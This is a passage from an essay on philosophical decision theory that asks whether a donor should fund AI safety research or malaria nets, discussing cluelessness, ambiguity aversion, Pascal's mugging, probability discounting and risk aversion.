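A natural rule, which philosophers call the maximality rule, is to prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every member of the set. This rule doesn't rank the gift against doing nothing, because the expected number of lives the gift saves is positive on some members and negative on others. It also doesn't rank the gift against nets that save two lives. Raising the top of the range to the earlier figure of 20 in 10 billion wouldn't change this, because the bottom would still be negative.

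The rule's lack of a verdict doesn't mean the options are equally good. If they were, improving one slightly would make it the better choice. But if the nets saved 2.2 lives instead of two, the rule would still give no verdict, because the gift saves 2.4 according to one member of the set.

The rule can still rank options whose ranges overlap. Suppose a second research project has the same effects as the first but also saves one life for certain. Counting people alive today, the first is worth between −0.8 and 2.4 lives and the second between 0.2 and 3.4. The second is one life better under every probability in the set, so the donor should prefer it.

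### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen argues that an impartial donor who follows the maximality rule doesn't have to prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends an average of $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a child's life for less. But nearly all the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-run effects, and the evidence about those is so ambiguous that a reasonable set of probabilities will include at least one on which Make-A-Wish does more good.

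A very small increase in extinction risk is enough to produce such a member. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, an increase of 1 in 50 trillion would cancel out the two lives the nets save.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version with invented numbers. The nets are worth 10 units to one child, and the wish is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations gain 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor funds the nets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. The nets are better only if the chance that resources run out after funding them is below 36%.

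Mogensen expects a similar result for gifts that aim to reduce extinction risk, because there is little good evidence that they work. If he is right, the rule can't rank AI safety, nets and wishes against one another. He admits he can't prove the evidence is ambiguous enough. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

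Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, gives a reason to doubt that long-run effects matter so much in most decisions. When evidence is weak, he argues, we should stay close to a prior on which good and bad effects are equally likely, so the two mostly cancel. Effects also fade faster than people expect. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. On this view, the two lives saved by the nets would usually decide the matter. But the view represents ignorance with a single balanced probability distribution, which Mogensen thinks the evidence doesn't justify.

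The maximality rule also has a drawback, which the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated with two bets. The first wins $15 if some event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the event's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in that range, so the rule permits a person to refuse both and give up the guaranteed $5.

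### Possibilities missing from the model

A set of probabilities covers only the possibilities the donor has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have considered speeding up the scientific revolution. Donors today know that they are probably missing something equally important. Philosophers call this conscious unawareness.

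Greaves and MacAskill give three reasons why it doesn't require a new theory of choice:

- Every model leaves out detail, and missing a detail is like missing any other fact. A choice can still be reasonable given what the person knows.
- A model can include a catch-all category for "everything I haven't thought of".
- There may be better options that nobody has considered, but this doesn't make the known options any worse.

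Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks unawareness is much more damaging. According to *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), a call for essays criticising his work, he argues that we understand an action's total consequences too coarsely to support even a best guess about which action is better. If so, the first reply fails because the donor doesn't know enough to make either choice reasonable. The third reply deals with missing options but not with missing consequences of the options a donor already has.

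The second reply depends on the average effect the donor assigns to the catch-all. Suppose the possibilities in the model have a combined probability of 80% and an average net effect of 3 in 10 billion, which leaves 20% for the catch-all. If the catch-all's average effect is zero, the overall effect is 2.4 in 10 billion. If its average could be anywhere from minus 20 to plus 20 in 10 billion, the overall effect is between minus 1.6 and plus 6.4 in 10 billion, so the donor is again clueless about whether the donation does more good than harm.

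In the comments on the call for essays, a reader called Arepo defended treating unknown effects as zero until one learns more. DiGiovanni replied that this assumed symmetry between good and bad effects is implausible, because discovering one new consequence should also change a person's view of those still undiscovered. He added that choosing one precise probability over many others would be arbitrary, and he argues this at greater length in *Should you go with your best guess?*. Arepo answered that precise estimates work well in short-term decisions and that long-term ones are no different in principle. That seems hasty, because short-term forecasters can learn from their mistakes. But DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer any action to any other, a claim so sweeping that many people will doubt one of his premises.

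### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that donors who are clueless about some effects should set those effects aside, or "bracket" them, and decide on the basis of the rest. In the example of the wish and the nets, the donor would bracket the effects on future generations and choose the nets, which are ahead by 10 units to 1 on the remaining effects.

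The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, considers each person separately and ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can lead someone to choose a plan that is certain to do more harm than good. Suppose a plan gives Ann 1 unit for certain. If the summer is wet, it also takes 5 from Ben and gives Cara 3. If the summer is dry, it gives Ben 3 and takes 5 from Cara. Someone with no idea which is more likely would ignore Ben and Cara and adopt the plan for Ann's sake, although it does 1 unit of net harm in either case.

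Kollin and colleagues therefore favour top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Ann, Ben and Cara form such a group, so this version rules out the plan. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), Impartial Partially returns to the simpler version as a response centred on individual people.

Both versions can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A person with such preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up back at the original option with less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that people can avoid this by applying bracketing to a whole sequence of choices.

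They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term. Which use of the $10,000 it favours depends on how clear the near-term effects are. If the donor is confident that the gift to AI safety would save 16 people alive today in expectation, and is clueless only about future generations, bracketing favours AI safety over the nets. If the gift could as easily harm people alive today as help them, bracketing sets those effects aside too and favours the nets. A commenter on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* warns that unawareness can make even nearer effects unclear when the mechanisms are complex or unfamiliar, and AI research fits that description.

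### Acting on a best guess

A donor can also choose a probability and maximise expected value. With a best guess of 1 in 10 billion, the gift saves an expected 0.8 people alive today and the nets save two, so the nets are better. If the donor counts 10¹⁴ future lives, but only the nets' direct benefit, the gift is better by 10,000 lives to two. This method always gives an answer, but the answer may depend on a number that the donor can't defend. If the guess is just below zero, the nets are better in both calculations.

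Greaves and MacAskill think the evidence is better than this suggests. They say it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But a clueless donor claims only that this can't be ruled out. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, meaning ones that further evidence or thought could easily change. A donor with a fragile best guess can act on it now and still have good reason to keep investigating.

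### Avoiding unknown probabilities

Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although red and black can't both be less than 50% likely in the second. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies a standard formula for it to donations:

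**value = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value**

An α of one half is neutral, and a lower α means more aversion to ambiguity. The gift's range of −0.8 to 2.4 lives is worth 0.8 lives to a neutral donor and nothing to a donor with an α of one quarter. The gift is worth more than the nets only if α is above 0.875, which would be an unusually strong preference for ambiguity. For a donor who counts 10¹⁴ future lives, the gift is worth more once α is slightly above one quarter.

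Buchak also shows that splitting a donation can reduce ambiguity, but only if the unknown probabilities are linked. Suppose two research projects rely on opposing theories. If one theory is right, the first project saves five lives and the second saves one; if the other is right, the numbers reverse. Splitting the money evenly saves three lives either way. Splitting it between AI safety and nets doesn't reduce ambiguity in this way if their chances of success are unrelated.

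Greaves and MacAskill object that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in the difference their own gift makes. Suppose you will already win $100 if a red ball comes out of the unknown urn. A bet on black from the same urn looks ambiguous by itself, but adding it guarantees you the $100. Research to reduce existential risk can work the same way. Published estimates of the risk run from about 1% to 50%, and research that removes a fixed fraction of it does 50 times as much good if the highest estimate is right as it does if the lowest is, so it helps most where the outlook is worst. This defence works only if the donor is confident that the research reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though some philosophers defend it.

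### Choosing what does acceptably in many scenarios

Planners building a reservoir without knowing the future climate often look for a design that works acceptably in as many scenarios as possible, even if another design would work better in the most likely scenario. This approach is called robust satisficing. The table applies it to the donor's choice, counting only people alive today and the nets' direct benefit.

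| Use of the $10,000 | Research lowers risk by 3 in 10 billion | Research lowers risk by 1 in 10 billion | Research raises risk by 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half to each | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| AI safety | 2.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

If an acceptable result means saving at least one life, the nets pass in all three scenarios, the split in two and AI safety in one. If half a life is enough, the split also passes in all three. The donor doesn't need to say how likely each scenario is, but must choose the scenarios and the standard, and those choices can determine which options pass. The nets look safe partly because the table leaves out their long-run effects. If the donor counted 10¹⁴ future lives and added a scenario in which nets slightly raise the risk of extinction, the nets would fail too.

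The approach may be more useful for choosing between AI safety projects. A donor could look for one that would help whether powerful AI arrives quickly or slowly and would do little damage if its assumptions were wrong.

### Paying for information first

Before giving, the donor could spend some of the money on finding out more. Suppose a gift to AI safety is equally likely to lower the risk by 3 in 10 billion or raise it by 1 in 10 billion, and an investigation would reveal which. Without the investigation, the donor buys nets and saves two lives. With it, the donor funds AI safety if the gift would lower the risk and buys nets if it would raise it, saving an average of 2.2 lives if the investigation is free. The investigation is therefore worth up to about $900. A donor who counts 10¹⁴ future lives would fund AI safety without the investigation, and should pay up to a third of the $10,000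 for it to avoid making a harmful gift.

Investigating first can help even if the donor can't put a single probability on good news. If that probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the investigation is worth between about $200 and $1,500 to someone who counts only people alive today. If it costs less than $200, investigating first is better than either gift at every probability in that range. Under the maximality rule, the donor should therefore investigate first, although the rule doesn't rank one gift above the other.

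Real investigations are much less reliable. If this one were right only 75% of the time, good news would raise the gift's expected benefit to just 1.6 lives. The donor would still buy nets, so the investigation would have no value. With even odds beforehand, the investigation would have to be right more than 87.5% of the time to change the decision. A donor can find out whether an organisation needs money, or whether its critics have identified a specific danger, but can't expect an investigation to be that accurate about the long-run future.

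More information can also reveal new considerations on both sides and widen the range of reasonable probabilities. Mogensen notes that a donor who always judges options by their lowest expected value may therefore sometimes have to pay to avoid free information. This is a good reason not to adopt that extreme form of ambiguity aversion.

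## Whether to act on a very small chance of being decisive

Suppose the donor has settled these doubts and accepts that the $10,000 gift to AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by two in a billion. That is the earlier 3.5-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe minus the 1.5-in-a-billion chance of causing one, so there is a 99.9999995% chance that the gift makes no difference to whether one happens. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the gift still saves 200,000 lives in expectation, compared with two if the money goes to nets. Anyone who ranks options by expected value alone must choose AI safety. Many people think it unreasonable to give up a fairly dependable way of saving two lives for such a small chance of preventing catastrophe.

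### Pascal's mugging

In the best-known version of Pascal's mugging, by Nick Bostrom, a stranger claims to be an Operator from the Seventh Dimension. He offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for ten livres. Pascal is almost sure this is a lie. But if he gives the stranger even a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation. If Pascal thinks the chance is even lower, the stranger can promise more days.

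Pascal can't easily escape by setting the probability to zero. Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that someone who updates beliefs in the standard way can never raise a probability from zero. Pascal would have to go on disbelieving the stranger even after several trips to the Seventh Dimension. Kosonen calls the view that makes him pay "probability fanaticism". On this view, however small the probability, a large enough prize makes the gamble better than any certain modest benefit.

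The donor's odds greatly weaken a common defence of expected value, which is that the average result over many gambles will very probably be close to it. If each $10,000 gift had an independent two-in-a-billion chance of success, a donor would need about 350 million gifts, costing $3.5 trillion, for an even chance of at least one success. Kosonen tells a story in which Satan offers humanity a flip of a heavily biased coin every fifty years. Heads brings paradise, and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone. The coin will almost certainly never land heads, but the paradise would be so unimaginably large that people who maximise expected value accept all 20 million offers and suffer for a billion years.

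### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that any theory of choice must be reckless, timid or inconsistent. Suppose a donor can save two lives for certain and then receives a series of offers, each of which cuts the current chance of success by a hundredth and multiplies the number of lives by ten. A 99% chance of saving 20 people seems clearly better than a certainty of saving two, and every later swap has the same terms. But a donor who accepts 2,062 swaps is left with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving anyone.

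Suppose a donor who can save two lives for certain is offered a series of swaps, each of which saves ten times as many lives but has a slightly lower chance of success. A donor who accepts every swap is reckless, because they give up two certain lives for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. A donor who stops at some point is timid, because they turn down ten times as many lives to avoid a slightly lower chance of success. A donor who likes every swap but prefers the original two lives to the final gamble is inconsistent, because these preferences are circular.

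One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Kosonen finds this implausible in ethics because it implies that certainly saving some very large number of people is better than almost certainly saving any larger number, no matter how much larger. Another way to be timid is to ignore small probabilities.

### Where to draw the line

Philosophers call this policy probability discounting. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the 18th century, and others have suggested where the threshold should be:

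| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Does the gift's chance of helping count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore | No |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which keeps nobody awake | No |
| Bradley Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | Yes |

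Monton, who defends the policy today, thinks people may choose different thresholds within reason. Greaves and colleagues link his view to the idea that an altruist who makes sacrifices for a minute chance will almost certainly gain nothing from them, not even a more meaningful life. But the gift's chance of helping is seven million times his threshold, so someone who agreed with Monton could refuse to pay the mugger and still give to AI safety.

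A donor who uses a higher threshold must also decide what to apply it to. A 5% risk of extinction over the next century is too large to ignore. But if we divide it among the century's hours, the risk in each hour is 1 in 17.5 million, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. Kosonen considers a better version of discounting, which ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end. This avoids the problem, but it doesn't dismiss extinction, which falls in the middle because much better and much worse futures are both reasonably likely.

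### A money pump

Discounting also leaves people open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money for nothing. Kosonen describes one in general terms, and it works with these invented numbers. A gambler values every dollar equally and ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. The gambler prefers a 50% chance of $10 million to $1 million for certain, but prefers a 1-in-8,000 chance of $1 million to a 1-in-16,000 chance of $10 million, because the latter is below the threshold. A dealer can exploit this:

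1. The gambler holds a ticket with a 1-in-8,000 chance of winning $1 million. The dealer promises that if it wins, the gambler may swap the $1 million for a 50% chance of $10 million.
2. The gambler knows that the swap will look attractive if the ticket wins. Holding the ticket therefore amounts to a 1-in-16,000 chance of $10 million, which the gambler treats as worthless.
3. For $50, the dealer offers another ticket with the same 1-in-8,000 chance of $1 million but no swap. The gambler values this at $125 and pays.

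The gambler could have had the same thing free by keeping the original ticket and refusing the swap.

One answer is to decide in advance to refuse the swap and stick to that decision. Kosonen argues that this policy, combined with discounting, gives unacceptable advice in a similar case where the danger is a very bad outcome. Donors are unlikely to meet such a dealer, and the mugger case shows that people who maximise expected value are also vulnerable to something close to exploitation. But the pump does reveal a fault in discounting, which can make the same plan worthless before a coin is tossed and excellent afterwards.

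### Many small chances together

Discounting most threatens the case for the gift when it is applied to the chance of making a difference. Kosonen calls this the "no difference" argument. A catastrophe might happen whatever the donor does, not happen whatever the donor does, or depend on the gift. If the donor ignores the last possibility because it is so unlikely, a gift to AI safety counts as achieving nothing, and donating to the nets is the better choice.

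This rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose the risk from AI is 5% and the donor ignores any difference below two percentage points. Project A lowers the risk to 3%. Project B lowers it to 4% and saves one life, while nets save two lives. If the donor compares two options at a time, A beats the nets because a two-point difference counts. The nets beat B, and B beats A, because the donor ignores the one-point difference in each case and chooses the option that saves more lives.

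Kosonen's main reply uses the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. There are a million defence systems, each with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of deflecting it, and launching one costs a little. If everyone launches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995%. But operators who use Buffon's threshold ignore their own chance of success and consider only the cost, so nobody launches. To avoid this, Kosonen says, people who discount small chances must ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference. She thinks donors to AI safety have such a chance as a group, because Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate is that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. That figure is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. At the running example's rate, $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 5,000, which is above both.

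A lone donor can object that the group's chance is irrelevant because nobody controls the group. The asteroid example supports this objection, because the other launches make any one launch less likely to matter. If the other 999,999 operators launch, one more launch decides the outcome only if all of theirs miss, a chance of about 1 in 2 billion. Someone who maximises expected value would still launch, because even that chance saves about four of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation. Only someone who discounts very small chances needs to appeal to the group's chance to justify launching.

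Two theories would justify the appeal:

- *Rule consequentialism* tells people to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. "Launch" is clearly such a rule. "Give to AI safety" is less clear, because if everyone followed it the field would have far more money than it could use.
- *Evidential decision theory* counts an operator's launch as evidence that similar operators are launching too. For the gift to pass Buffon's threshold in this way, it would have to be evidence of about 50,000 gifts of the same size, or $500 million. Few donors could honestly believe that of their own decision.

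Kosonen's argument doesn't depend on either theory. If people would be wrong to consider the group, then a million people who all apply discounting correctly can cause a disaster they could have prevented, which is a strong reason to reject discounting. Her argument therefore does more to discredit discounting than to persuade a lone donor who still accepts it.

### If humanity lasts only 265 years

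Discounting might also favor nets by reducing the number of future people a donor counts. If the donor ignores unlikely possibilities such as settling other planets, too few people might remain to justify giving to AI safety. Kosonen tests this with $10,000, assuming that it could either buy enough nets to save 2.5 lives or, on a cautious estimate, lower the risk from AI by 1 in 10 billion. AI safety is then the better choice if more than 25 billion people would live after the next 100 years.

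With a steady population of 11 billion and an average life of 80 years, that takes 182 years. Humanity must also survive the first century, so its expected lifespan from today has to be at least 265 years. This corresponds to a constant extinction risk of 0.38% a year, or about 31% a century. Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, so Kosonen concludes that AI safety passes easily. By the same calculation, humanity's expected lifespan would have to be 900,000 years for preventing pandemics to pass, and 600 million years for tracking asteroids.

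The result is less secure than it seems. The calculation leaves out replacement by other donors and the chance of harm, which together cut the running example's estimate to a fifth. If they also cut this estimate to a fifth, and nets save two lives, humanity must last about 820 years for the gift to save as many. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the gift would then save about 1.3 people in the far future, and fewer than two even if we include everyone alive today or born this century. A falling population would reduce this further. The calculation also treats a prevented birth as equivalent to a death. At the running example's chance of two in a billion, none of these problems changes the comparison, because the gift saves more of the people alive today than the nets do.

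### Disliking the risk of achieving nothing

A donor might take small probabilities at face value and still strongly dislike the risk of giving $10,000 for nothing. Economists model risk aversion by giving each additional gain less weight than the last. Suppose a donor scores a gift by the square root of the number of lives it saves. The nets, which save two lives, score 1.4. A two-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁴ people scores only 0.02, so this donor would choose the nets.

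This donor is averse to risk in the difference they personally make, which isn't the same as being averse to risk in how the world goes. Greaves and colleagues use an example to show how the first kind of aversion can go wrong. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed.

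If the harm is equivalent to a tenth of a life, the safe project is worth 1.9 lives and the risky one is worth two lives on average. Rio and Renzo both dislike risk in their own results, so both choose the safe project, and together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain. They agree about what is good, and their choices led to a worse outcome by that shared standard. Donors could make the same mistake by avoiding research projects that bet on opposing theories.

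The problem can arise even with one person. Suppose that without a donor's help, ten people will survive if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Gift A saves ten more people either way, leaving 20 survivors on heads and 10 on tails. Gift B saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails, leaving 10 survivors or 21. Each gift has a 50% chance of leaving ten survivors, but in the other case B leaves 21 and A leaves 20, so B is plainly better for the world. Yet a donor who dislikes risk in their own contribution prefers A, which is certain to save ten. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given number of survivors and more likely to reach some numbers.

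The usual defence of this preference is that people want their lives to mean something. Someone who pays for bed nets can reasonably believe that they saved a child, while someone who pays for AI safety research has probably changed nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains the preference but doubt that it justifies it, at least for donors who hoped to find meaning in being benevolent, because a truly benevolent person wants a better world and doesn't mind who improves it. That seems right about donors whose only aim is to do good. It has less force against someone who openly wants a personal achievement too, and such a person has no obligation to be purely benevolent with every dollar.

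In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) is sympathetic to this kind of risk aversion but rejects the standard version, partly because it favours doing nothing. Almost any act could have huge unforeseen effects, good or bad, and a person who gives extra weight to the bad ones will rarely act. One of his alternatives gives less than proportional weight to both very large gains and very large losses. It still favours modest, likely benefits, but without a bias towards inaction.

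Another alternative is to compare the options with each other instead of with doing nothing, and this can favour long shots. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. For someone already planning to take the long shot, switching to the certain life is a gamble with a small chance of saving 999,999 fewer people, so risk aversion counts heavily against it.

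### Pettigrew's argument from ordinary risk aversion

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that aversion to risk in how the world goes may count against preventing catastrophes, even though it seems to favour preventing them. He starts with Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between a reserve where she will see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected number of new species, 50 rather than 49, but preferring the first seems perfectly rational.

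Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory of risk, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. For a choice like Sheila's, the rule is:

**value = worst outcome + *R*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome)**

Here *p* is the chance of the best outcome and *R* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the value is the ordinary expected value. If *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the even chance of 100 species is worth about 35 species.

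He then imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to give humanity a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to bring about painless extinction. The table gives values in years of extremely happy life, and its last two columns show changes in probability, in units of one in 10 billion.

| Future | Value | Chance without a gift | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
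|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinct within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The Happy Future Fund has the higher expected value, because it adds three times as much to the chance of the best future as to the chance of the worst. But for someone with *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, a small increase in the chance of the best future counts for only 0.15% of its usual weight, while a small increase in the chance of the worst counts for 150%. The harm then counts for more than 300 times as much as the benefit, and the Quiet End Foundation is the best option. Much milder risk aversion is enough to make the Happy Future Fund worse than doing nothing. On these figures, it is worse for anyone who would accept 47 species for certain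 instead of an even chance of 100.

Pettigrew thinks the conclusion may apply even to people who don't mind risk. He imagines that the leader of eight roped climbers must choose, without consulting them, between turning back and taking a dangerous route to the summit. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because decisions that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the most cautious among them.

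He presents this as a challenge to how longtermists reason, and acknowledges that many people will take it as proof that the reasoning is wrong. Someone could reject Buchak's theory, or hold that art and knowledge make a good future better by more than misery makes a bad one worse. For the AI safety gift, the most important assumption is that protecting the future also makes a long and miserable one more likely. If safety research instead makes it less likely that an AI or a dictator will create vast suffering, the same aversion to risk is a strong reason to fund it. Buchak herself used the same theory to conclude that preventing extinction should take priority over improving the health of people alive today.

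### How uncertainty about everything else changes the choice

Tarsney (2019) proposes in *Exceeding Expectations* that a person may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. This seems to permit almost any attitude to risk. A two-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁴ people doesn't dominate the nets, because the nets are far more likely to save at least one person.

But a donor who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much value it already contains. Tarsney shows that enough uncertainty about this makes an option with a higher expected value dominate the alternatives, provided that extreme totals aren't too unlikely, which rules out a bell curve. This is because saving two lives helps the world reach any given total only if it would otherwise have fallen short by two lives or fewer, while a success with 10¹⁴ lives helps in nearly every case where the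 world would have fallen short.

Suppose the donor's estimate of everything else is typically wrong by *L* lives, and the probability of larger errors falls exponentially. When the world falls short, the chance that it does so by two lives or fewer is at most about 2/*L*. A long shot with probability *p* therefore dominates the nets if:

***p* ≥ 2 ÷ *L***

*L* must be at least a billion lives if the probability is two in a billion, and at least two quadrillion if it is one in a quadrillion. So under the theory, people must accept fairly small chances but may decline extremely small ones, with no fixed threshold between them.

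The chance of harm greatly affects how large *L* must be. If the gift has a 3.5-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives and a 1.5-in-a-billion chance of causing the loss of as many, *L* must be at least about 120 trillion. If *L* is smaller, the gift makes the very worst totals noticeably more likely. The uncertainty must also be independent of what the gift does, so uncertainty about humanity's survival doesn't count, though uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe might. If there isn't enough independent uncertainty, neither gift dominates, and Tarsney's theory allows the donor to choose either.

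### Voting and seat belts

People often act on very small chances. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that rules out the usual longtermist projects without also ruling out voting, fastening a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors. The gift's chance of preventing a catastrophe is about a fifth of the average American voter's 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If a seat belt cuts the chance of dying on a short drive from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million, fastening it has a 1-in-20-million chance of saving the driver's life.

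A defender of discounting can reply that people should judge repeated choices together. Over 40,000 drives, a seat belt has a 1-in-500 chance of saving a life, which is enough to justify wearing it. But the same reasoning doesn't justify voting, because someone who votes in 15 presidential elections still has only about a 1-in-4-million chance of deciding one, below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Some people conclude that voting is pointless, and others vote out of duty, so the comparison won't persuade everyone.

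Kokotajlo thinks it is naive to dismiss longtermists as victims of Pascal's mugging, and just as naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at odds of one in a quadrillion. The gift's odds are much closer to a voter's than to one in a quadrillion, but the evidence that it will do good is weaker than the evidence for these everyday choices. Crash records show that seat belts save many more people than they harm, and an extra vote for one candidate can't elect the other. In the running example, if the gift has any effect, there is a 30% chance that the effect is harmful, and that figure is a guess.
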